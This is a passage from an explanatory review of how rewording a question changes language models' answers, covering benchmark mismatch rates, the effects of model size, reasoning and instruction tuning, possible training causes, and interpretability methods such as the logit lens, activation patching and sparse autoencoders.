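For models that do attempt answers, many of the changes on SimpleQA have nothing to do with whether the model can recall the fact. Qwen-3 32B got only 4.2% of the original questions right. Its mismatch rate was 15.0%, but only about 2 of those 15 points involve a right answer to either wording. The other 13 are switches between a wrong answer and declining to answer. For GPT-4.1, which gets more of the questions right, about 9 of the 14 points involve a right answer.

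A switch from "I don't know" to a false answer still matters to the user. But it shows that wording affects whether the model guesses, not whether it can produce the correct answer.

When questions were reworded, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost a much larger share of their right answers about obscure facts than of their right answers to school mathematics. GPT-4o got 19.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, right as originally worded. For 31.9% of those questions, most of its answers across the rewordings were not right. The loss for GPT-4.1 was 11.3%. On TruthfulQA the two models lost 11.2% and 5.8% of their right answers, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they lost only about 2% each.

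Rewording also rescues wrong answers. GPT-4.1 failed 58 GSM8K questions in their original wording, and for 13 of them its majority answer was right.

### Does size help?

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally change their answers less. From the smallest model to the largest, the mismatch rate falls from 17.7% to 4.1% on GSM8K and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA. SimpleQA is the exception, because the 0.6B model declined to answer 90.3% of the questions and so had few answers to change.

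Larger models are also more accurate, however, which by itself limits how often their answers can disagree. One way to allow for this is to divide the observed disagreement between two random wordings by 2A(1−A), where A is average accuracy. That is how often two answers would disagree if they had the same overall accuracy but no connection to the question. By the formula of Srikanth and colleagues, the ratio is also the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording. For GSM8K, the published figures give:

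| Qwen 3 model | Average accuracy | Observed disagreement | 2A(1−A) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 58.3% | 23% | 48.6% | 0.47 |
| 1.7B | 77.4% | 16% | 35.0% | 0.46 |
| 4B | 85.6% | 12% | 24.7% | 0.49 |
| 8B | 87.0% | 11% | 22.6% | 0.49 |
| 14B | 89.0% | 9% | 19.6% | 0.46 |
| 32B | 88.9% | 9% | 19.7% | 0.46 |

The ratio hardly changes, although the largest model is more than fifty times the size of the smallest. Wording accounts for just under half of the variance at every size, and larger models flip less on these problems because they make fewer errors. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation with three labels gives 0.36 for the 0.6B model and 0.24 for the 32B model, so the larger model seems to be somewhat more stable there than its higher accuracy alone would explain.

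RoParQ also found that larger models were more consistent, but its results are harder to interpret. Choi tested Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation across the three wordings of a question was about 22, 11 and 10 points, respectively. On mathematics, it was about 26, 12 and 7 points. The drop from 8B to 70B looks large partly because Choi selected questions that the 8B model answered inconsistently. The comparison between 70B and 405B doesn't have that problem, and it shows a clear difference only in mathematics.

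Even within a model family, the larger model isn't always more consistent. On the mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B had an average deviation of about 4 points, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of about 6. Choi suggests that the smaller model may have benefited from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

### Does reasoning help?

The Qwen 3 models can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first, so Faghih and colleagues could compare the two modes in the same model. Each cell gives the mismatch rate without reasoning and then with it.

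| Qwen 3 model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
| 4B | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8B | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
| 14B | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
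| 32B | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

Reasoning reduced mismatch at every size on three of the benchmarks, and most strongly on competition mathematics. This makes sense for problems that a model can work out, because correct working gives the same answer however the problem is worded. For example, a model may approach two wordings of an algebra problem differently and still get the same number.

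On SimpleQA, reasoning made four of the six models less consistent. A model can't work out an obscure fact that it never learned, and accuracy stayed below 4% for all six. But reasoning did change how often they attempted an answer. With reasoning, the 14B model declined 60.0% of the questions in their original wording, up from 24.8%, and the 0.6B model declined 38.2%, down from 90.3%. Both moved closer to an even split between answering and declining, so a new wording can more easily change whether they answer.

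The two modes were scored on somewhat different sets of questions, so small differences between their results are unreliable. On TruthfulQA, for example, the results for the 32B model cover 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

Even the best results with reasoning show some instability. The 32B model with reasoning solved all 141 MATH-500 problems in their original wording, but its majority answer was wrong on three of them.

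RoParQ includes one dedicated reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It was less consistent, especially on mathematics, than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't produce long reasoning of that kind. But Claude wrote one of the three wordings of every question, which may have given it an advantage.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern within the Qwen family continues, the frontier models of 2026 should rarely flip on school mathematics, because they get so little of it wrong. It is much harder to infer from these results how often they flip on questions at the edge of their knowledge.

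### Evidence that models are stable

Rewording questions mostly doesn't change which of two models scores higher. Average accuracy moved so little in the tests by Faghih and colleagues that a model that was clearly better on the original questions was normally better on the paraphrases too. They cite *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which similarly found that rankings stayed largely intact, although paraphrasing lowered scores significantly. The original wording is therefore often enough to tell which of two models is stronger, unless their scores are close. But rankings are little help in predicting whether either model will give the same answer to two users who word a question differently.

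Models also tend to give similar responses when an open-ended request is repeated unchanged. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per request from each model, with settings that encourage variety. They measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among the 50 responses to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses paired at random across all the requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

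Different models also gave similar responses. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 responses centered on the idea that time is a river or, less often, a weaver. Paraphrased requests produced some of the same phrases word for word.

These results are compatible with frequent flips on factual questions. A model may return to the same image of a river whatever the wording and still change a date or a diagnosis. Embedding similarity would miss much of what Faghih and colleagues counted.

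### Does rigid scoring create the inconsistency?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. If that happens with some wordings of a question and not others, the model looks inconsistent even though only the form of its answers has changed. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work.

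They tested seven models on six benchmarks and used GPT-4o to write 12 templates for the instructions around each question. The templates varied the task wording, the option labels and the request for an answer. The researchers scored the answers in two ways.

The first method used traditional automatic scoring, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, without having it write out an answer. If a template leads a model to begin with "The correct answer is", the probability of "A" or "B" as its first token may be a poor guide to the option it eventually chooses. In the second method, another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the written answer matched the correct one.

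The difference was very large for Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates. It may be a slip for 1.7.)

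The rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues compared them with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. Identical rankings give 1, and with four models a swap between two neighbours gives 0.8. For the four open models, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science benchmark, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The higher figures that the paper emphasises, such as 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, include three proprietary models that the first method couldn't score.

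This is convincing evidence against claims of large accuracy swings that are based on option probabilities. It is much weaker evidence about whether individual answers are stable, but Hua and colleagues also collected the data needed to check that. They collected one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates and had people mark every answer as right or wrong. The table gives the share of questions on which all 12 answers got the same mark.

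| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues read the 73% as a sign that templates have minimal impact, but on the other 27% of questions, changing only the instructions turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The models used greedy decoding and people marked the answers, so neither random sampling nor a rigid marking program can explain those changes. The high figure for SimpleQA isn't very reassuring either, since GPT-4.1-mini gets most of those questions wrong however they are worded.

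This objection is weaker against Faghih and colleagues, because their model graders could mark a right answer as correct even in an unexpected form. They used a program to grade mathematics, but *Flaw or Artifact?* found that a careful program gave nearly the same results as a model grader on such problems. A grading mistake on one wording can still make answers appear to conflict when they don't, though requiring several graders to agree should remove many such cases.

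### Do faulty paraphrases create it?

Some conflicting answers may come from paraphrases that accidentally changed the question. Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases can matter a great deal when each question has several paraphrases.

Faulty paraphrases could in principle account for all of GPT-4.1's conflicting results on GSM8K, which affected 26.5% of the questions. GSM8K had an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question, with 92.4% human agreement. If every disagreement was a faulty paraphrase and the faults were spread at random, 49% of the questions (1 − 0.924^8.44) would have at least one.

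The mismatch rate is much less vulnerable, because one bad paraphrase among eight rarely changes the majority answer. It is therefore the better figure to check under stricter filtering. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the mismatch rates on GSM8K changed as follows:

| Model | Original filter | With GPT-5 as second judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
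| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

A stricter filter reduced the stronger models' mismatch rate by between a quarter and a half. Each fall amounts to only about ten questions, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but faulty paraphrases seem to explain a sizeable part of the little mismatch strong models show on easy mathematics. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is, which is right only for the weaker models.

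The average scores suggest the same. All 13 models were less accurate on the GSM8K paraphrases than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. For GPT-4.1, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points but majority-vote accuracy fell by only 0.4, and the other strong models show a similar gap. A few bad wordings per question would produce this pattern, since they lower the average without changing the majority answer. If the drop occurred because the original questions had leaked into the models' training data and made the original wording easier, majority-vote accuracy should have fallen about as much as average accuracy.

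Ambiguous questions are harder to exclude. "How big is Australia?" and "What is the size of Australia?" could both refer to area or population. A filter that compares the two questions would rightly accept them as equivalent, but a model might answer one with the area and the other with the population. Faghih and colleagues don't report such questions separately. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer should be the least ambiguous, and the small models still changed many of their answers to those.

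### Would the same prompt have given different answers anyway?

Random sampling changes some answers even when the prompt stays the same. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Unstable Intelligence*, using 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in business journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, repeated the identical prompt ten times, and compared the answers with the published findings. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

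| Result over ten identical prompts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues emphasise that in 2025 the model got more than a quarter of the hypotheses wrong at least once. It got half of these wrong every time, which is an error but not an inconsistency. Its answers were inconsistent on 13.2% of the hypotheses.

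Part of the agreement comes from a bias towards answering "true". In 2025, ChatGPT was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support. A model with such a strong bias will often repeat the same answer, whether or not that answer is well founded.

With a similar model and task, a study that samples one answer per wording could therefore find conflicting answers to about one question in eight even if the wording had no effect. Both Faghih and colleagues and Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes most of this variation but not always all of it, especially when a model runs on a company's servers. Running each original prompt several times would show how much variation remained. But variation on company servers can't explain the highest mismatch rates, because those come from small Qwen models, which anyone can run on their own machines.

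### Wording and health advice

People who ask chatbots about their symptoms rarely describe them as a textbook would. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK and ten medical scenarios. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

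In a study described in *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by CNA, participants who used a chatbot identified the right condition about 34% of the time and chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than the control group. When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots diagnosed 94% of them correctly.

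Most of that gap can't be attributed to paraphrasing. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from participants leaving out important symptoms or giving too little detail. One person reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found incomplete or incorrect information from participants and misleading or incorrect information from the models.

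One example does involve wording, and Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but described it slightly differently. One participant's chatbot treated the problem as minor, while the other's advised going to the emergency room.

The example shows how much can depend on a description, but the trial wasn't designed to measure the effect of wording. The participants chose their own words, so one description may have included a medical clue that the other lacked, such as that a headache was "sudden". The conversations also ran over several turns, and the same opening message might have led to different advice if it had been sent again.

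## Why does training leave answers dependent on wording?

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token of existing text. This task doesn't require the model to answer two wordings of a question the same way, so any consistency it has is a side effect of learning to predict text well.

Researchers have proposed three reasons why training leaves answers dependent on wording. Models may handle familiar wordings better, they may store a fact in a way that only some wordings can retrieve, and they may rate some answers only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so that a small change in wording flips them. Only the retrieval explanation is supported by experiments that changed the training text and measured the result. The evidence for the other two is mostly correlational.

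### What next-token training rewards

For a text with tokens x(1) to x(T), training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

L = − Σ log P(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

where the sum runs over all T tokens. Each token adds little to the loss if the model gave it a high probability. Suppose the training text contains "What is the capital of Australia? Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 at that point. This adds −log 0.9, or about 0.1, to the loss. The same model might give "Canberra" only 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.6 after "Name the capital city of Australia". That adds nothing to the loss unless the training text also contains this second wording with an answer after it.

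To reward consistency directly, the loss would need a term that compares the two wordings, q and q′:

L(total) = L + λ × D(P(answer | q), P(answer | q′))

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets how much this counts. One choice for D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes the average M of the two distributions P and Q and measures how far each lies from it:

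JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log[Q(a)/M(a)]

If the model gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 under the first wording, and 0.4 and 0.6 under the second, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35 and the divergence is about 0.15. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities are identical under both wordings. Hejabi and colleagues add terms of this kind in later training because, they point out, the ordinary loss raises an answer's probability within each wording without bringing the probabilities under different wordings closer together. The extra term is also zero if the model gives "Sydney" 0.9 under both wordings, so training still needs the part of the loss that rewards correct answers.

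Even a perfect predictor of text could answer inconsistently. Suppose a formal wording appears mostly in quizzes with answer keys, while a casual one appears mostly on forums where people often reply "Sydney". The best prediction after the casual wording would be "Sydney", and more training on the same text would only make the model more likely to give that answer. It is hard to say how often this happens with real questions.

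Models are somewhat consistent across wordings because the same weights process all of them. A weight change that makes "Canberra" more likely after one wording of a question about Australia's capital will usually make it more likely after similar wordings too. The size of this effect depends on the wording, the fact and the rest of the training text.

### Do familiar wordings work better?

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that a prompt works better when the model has seen more language like it. They first searched for exact copies of prompts in the training text of OPT, a family of models from Meta, but found only 9 of the 108 prompts for one task. They therefore used perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity:

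perplexity = exp(L/T)

A prompt's perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token on that prompt, using the same loss as in training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

They wrote a few prompts for each task and used GPT-3 and automatic translation to expand them to about 100 or more. Accuracy varied widely between prompts. OPT-175B sorted news articles by topic correctly 40.9% of the time when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time when asked "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The table gives the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy for OPT-175B and for Bloom, an open multilingual model. A negative correlation means that more familiar prompts tended to work better.

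| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions in text | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

For OPT-175B, perplexity accounts for 59% of the variance between prompts on AG News but only 4% on Newspop, based on the squared correlations. On film reviews and tweets, the correlation is weak and has the opposite sign.

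Part of the correlation may have a cause other than familiarity. In a word-translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the word had lower perplexity and worked better. The quotation marks may have helped by marking where the word began and ended. For OPT-175B, the correlation was weaker among only the prompts with quotation marks (−0.28 to −0.38) than among all prompts (−0.44 to −0.48).

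Comparing OPT-175B with Bloom also suggests that familiarity plays a limited role in how well a prompt works. On average, the two models shared 7.1 of their ten most familiar prompts (those with the lowest perplexity) but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested the effect of rare wording more directly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each GSM8K problem ten times in common words and ten times in rare ones. They scored each version by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies in public word lists and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions. Three annotators checked that the meaning was unchanged, which left 738 problems. Switching from the rare to the common wording raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. On commonsense questions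 the gain was only about two points.

These gains may not come from familiarity, because the rewriting prompt specified words that were "less common, more complex". The rare versions of the math problems were about two school grades harder to read by a standard readability formula. In a translation test, common wordings still did better when Lu and colleagues compared only sentences of equal grammatical depth, but those sentences could still have differed in other kinds of difficulty. The accuracies are also oddly low. Llama-3 8B, a far smaller model than DeepSeek-V3, solved 77.8% of the original GSM8K problems in a test by Faghih and colleagues, so the prompts or the scoring may have caused some of the errors.

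In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), rare words cause errors in some grammatical patterns but not in others. The study varies the rarity of words within fixed patterns and tests whether models can tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. For one pattern with passive verbs, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. For another pattern, with causative verbs, accuracy hardly changed between common words (73.8%) and the rarest (74.1%) when the test compared the probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences.

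*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested whether paraphrases that worked better than the original prompts were also closer to training text. It searched for each prompt's closest match in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, and found no evidence that the better paraphrases had closer matches than the originals. FineWeb is a stand-in for the text that the tested models learned from, and a prompt can consist of common words without closely resembling any one document. Still, the result counts against the idea that a paraphrase works better because nearly the same sentence appeared in the model's training text.

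Overall, unusual wording does seem to lower accuracy on some tasks, but none of these experiments changed how often a wording appeared in training.

### Can a model store a fact without being able to retrieve it?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the training text by inventing 100,000 people and writing a six-sentence biography for each. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger "was born on October 2, 1996" and "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ."

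They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models with the same kinds of questions about the other half, who had appeared in the training data only in biographies.

With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Varying the biographies changed the result dramatically:

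| Biographies of each person in the training text | Test questions right |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, and applied them at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had been trained on five shuffled wordings per person, the probe was nearly always correct even before the biography had stated any of the facts.

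When the facts always come in the same order, a model can predict the employer from the preceding birth date, university and major, without linking it to the person's name. A question gives only the name, so a model that relies on those other cues fails to answer it. If the order and wording vary, the name is the only cue that is always present, and the model links each fact to it. Birth dates fit this explanation, since they came straight after the name in every fixed-order biography, and the models got 33% of them right even with one biography per person.

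Two further results show that a model doesn't always need to see a fact in several wordings to answer questions about it. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. When they reworded the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for people whose biographies appeared in only one wording. Models that see enough variation seem to learn a general way of associating facts with names.

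The researchers changed only the training text, so the experiment shows that variety in the text causes the difference in retrieval. Model size doesn't explain the failure, since a model with 682 million parameters also failed when trained on one biography per person, and Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from later work with a billion parameters and 20 million people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses their design, cites evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do.

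The experiment didn't measure flips, however, because it used only one question wording for each fact. It compared a statement in the training text with a question about it, not two paraphrases of a question. It is a reasonable guess that a real model can retrieve a rarely mentioned fact only when the question resembles the few sentences it learned the fact from. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o lost far more of its right answers on obscure facts than on school mathematics when questions were reworded. But difficulty in retrieving facts can't explain most flips on school mathematics, because those problems include the numbers the model needs.

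### Why weakly preferred answers flip

Suppose a model scores "yes" higher than "no", and a rewording shifts the margin between them by about 1 in either direction. A margin of 5 becomes about 4 or 6, so the answer stays "yes". A margin of 0.4 becomes about 1.4 or −0.6, and at −0.6 the answer flips to "no". The same shift changes the answer only when the original margin is close to zero, the decision boundary.

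In practice the shifts will vary. If they follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the results for s = 1. The last column assumes eight independent rewordings, roughly the number per GSM8K problem in the test by Faghih and colleagues.

| Margin | Probability of the preferred answer | Chance that one rewording flips it | Chance that at least one of eight does |
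|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 34% | 97% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

If this simple model is right, a language model's low-confidence answers should flip most often. Flips should go in both directions, since rewording can correct a weakly preferred wrong answer as easily as it can make a right one wrong. Confident wrong answers should be as stable as confident right ones. Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change.

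The last three predictions match results from earlier sections: flips in both directions, a cluster of school statistics questions that models consistently got wrong, and averages that barely changed. The most direct evidence for the first prediction comes from *ProSA* (2024), which tested models on CommonsenseQA with several prompts for each question. It measured confidence as the probability a model gave its preferred option under each prompt, and found that the more confident a model was on a question, the less its results depended on the prompt. This isn't true by definition, because a model could be confident but inconsistent if it picked option A with 95% probability under one prompt and option B with 95% under another.

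The finding is only a correlation. If a fact appears in many wordings in the training text, a model may be both more confident about it and better able to retrieve it however the question is worded. Confidence and consistency would then be correlated even if small margins caused none of the flips. To test whether small margins cause flips, researchers would need to change the margin on a question without changing how the model learned the answer.

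Faghih and colleagues found that models of middling accuracy had the widest gap between the number of questions they got right in at least one wording and the number they got right in every wording. This also fits the idea that rewording flips close calls. Strong models should have large margins in favour of the right answer on most questions, and weak models large margins against it, so middling models should have the most close calls. But a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong has little room for mixed results, so this pattern would appear to some extent whatever caused the flips.

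High confidence by itself doesn't guarantee stability, because the formula depends on the ratio of the margin to the size of the shifts. If further training doubled every margin, it would double the shifts too, so the model would look much more confident but exactly the same answers would flip. The size of the shifts also differs between questions. In the pleural effusion example, a rewording flipped an answer with a margin of 8.75, which is far from the boundary, so a full explanation also has to cover why some rewordings have such large effects.

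### Does instruction tuning help?

Developers turn a next-token predictor into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good responses. The examples often include similar requests worded differently, with similar responses, so this training might make a model more consistent even though the loss still has no term for consistency.

*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared Meta's original LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different set of instructions.

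| Measure | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 31.1% | 33.6% to 45.3% |
| Gap between best and worst of three instructions on MMLU | 1.6 points | 0.2 to 1.1 points |
| Same answer to paraphrases of a fact (ParaRel) | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% |
| Same answer to paraphrases in classification tasks | 84.7% | 84.8% to 89.4% |

All ten versions had a smaller gap on MMLU, but the gap compares average accuracies, so it would miss changes in individual answers that cancel out. ParaRel compares individual answers, and there the benefit was less clear. The original model's score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across different surrounding prompts, and only six of the ten versions beat it by more than that. The best version still gave different answers to 15.2% of paraphrase pairs, down from 18.1% before tuning.

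Fierro and colleagues also examined how the models recalled the facts in ParaRel. After instruction tuning, the activations at the subject's name contained more information about the subject. Those at "Homeland", for example, would yield more words related to the series. But the study found no evidence that tuning improved how the models represented the relation, which ParaRel rewords (for example, from "premiered on" to "originally aired on"). Tuning may have made the right answer easier to find without making the models represent the two phrasings more similarly.

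Some of the difference between the original model and the tuned versions may come from their prompts. The original doesn't follow instructions, so the researchers prompted it differently. The ten tuned versions differ only in their instruction data, yet one scored lower than the original on ParaRel, so the effect of tuning depends on what the data contain.

Later instruction-tuned models still lose accuracy when questions are reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6 to 10 points on ARC's school science questions for the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, although some wrong answers also became right. It didn't test the untuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning helped. Faulty paraphrases would also lower accuracy.

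Instruction tuning may also create a dependence on familiar wording. According to the survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), tuned models cope with tiny changes to an instruction but not with larger ones. In one study it describes, models tuned on bare task names failed to follow instructions written as full sentences. In another, models tuned on paragraph-length instructions did worse with instructions shortened to a sentence.

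## What differs inside the model when a paraphrase changes the answer?

To explain why some rewordings shift the margin as far as in MedGemma-4B's pleural effusion example, researchers examine the model's activations.

Two wordings never produce the same final vector, and even trivial edits alter the model's computation, so the hard part is finding the differences that change the answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares two prompt templates that differed only in capitalization, such as "Answer" and "ANSWER". The model gave the same correct answer both times, but many of the effects that combinations of input words had on that answer changed in size or sign.

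### Reading an answer before the last layer

A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into token probabilities. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. *Hallucination-R1* uses it to calculate, at each layer i,

d(i) = log P(i, correct answer) − log P(i, wrong answer)

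where each probability is for the answer's first token and the wrong answer is the one that the paraphrase produced. In its examples, the original and reworded questions have similar values of d through the early and middle layers. In the late layers, the original question moves towards the correct answer and the paraphrase towards a wrong one, such as "film" or "English".

These are only a few examples, and the logit lens can miss early differences. Its conversion is designed for the last layer's vectors, so a middle layer may already contain the decisive difference in a form the lens can't detect.

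### Activation patching, step by step

The logit lens only reads activations. Activation patching changes them, so it can test whether a particular difference affects the answer:

1. Run the model on the original question and store its activations.
2. Run it on the paraphrase and record the new margin.
3. Run it on the paraphrase again, but at one layer and one token replace the activations with the stored ones. The remaining layers then compute their results from the replacement.
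4. Compare the margins.

The share of the shift that the patch recovers is

R = (m(patched) − m(paraphrase)) / (m(original) − m(paraphrase))

If the margins are 3 for the original, −1 for the paraphrase and 1 after patching, R is 0.5. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses an equivalent formula. Some studies instead count restored answers. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) patches maths questions that Gemma-2-9B-it got wrong only after a reordering, and reports the share that the model answers correctly after patching.

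The result of patching activations depends heavily on which token a researcher patches. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a model "the actor will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the ___", and patches in activations from a version with "linguist" in place of "actor". In early layers, the patch works at the word "actor". In late layers, it works at the last token, because attention heads have moved the information there by then.

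The last layer's vector at the last token determines the output, so patching that vector restores the original answer whatever caused the difference. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* leaves out the final layer for this reason. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found weak effects in early layers and strong effects in late layers on a task that didn't involve paraphrases, so that pattern alone is weak evidence about rewording.

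### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a vector

Patching a whole vector can show that something in it matters, but not what. In MedGemma-4B each vector has 2,560 entries, and a single entry seldom has a recognisable meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the vector as a longer list of features and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(W(enc) h + b)

ĥ = W(dec) f

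Here h is the original vector, f is the list of features and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder learns W(enc), b and W(dec) by training to rebuild h accurately while keeping most features at zero. Each feature has a fixed direction in W(dec), and ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. A researcher can therefore remove one feature from the model's activations by subtracting its share of the sum.

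Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean. Researchers infer that from the text that activates them, and their labels can be wrong.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders that Google trained on Gemma, the general model behind MedGemma. The layer 17 autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 70 to 77 are active at each token. Because MedGemma was trained further on medical data, they first checked that the autoencoders still worked on it. The reconstructions captured about 99.7% of the variance in the model's original vectors, on both medical and general text. This shows that the features still add up to the right vector, but it doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same kind of text.

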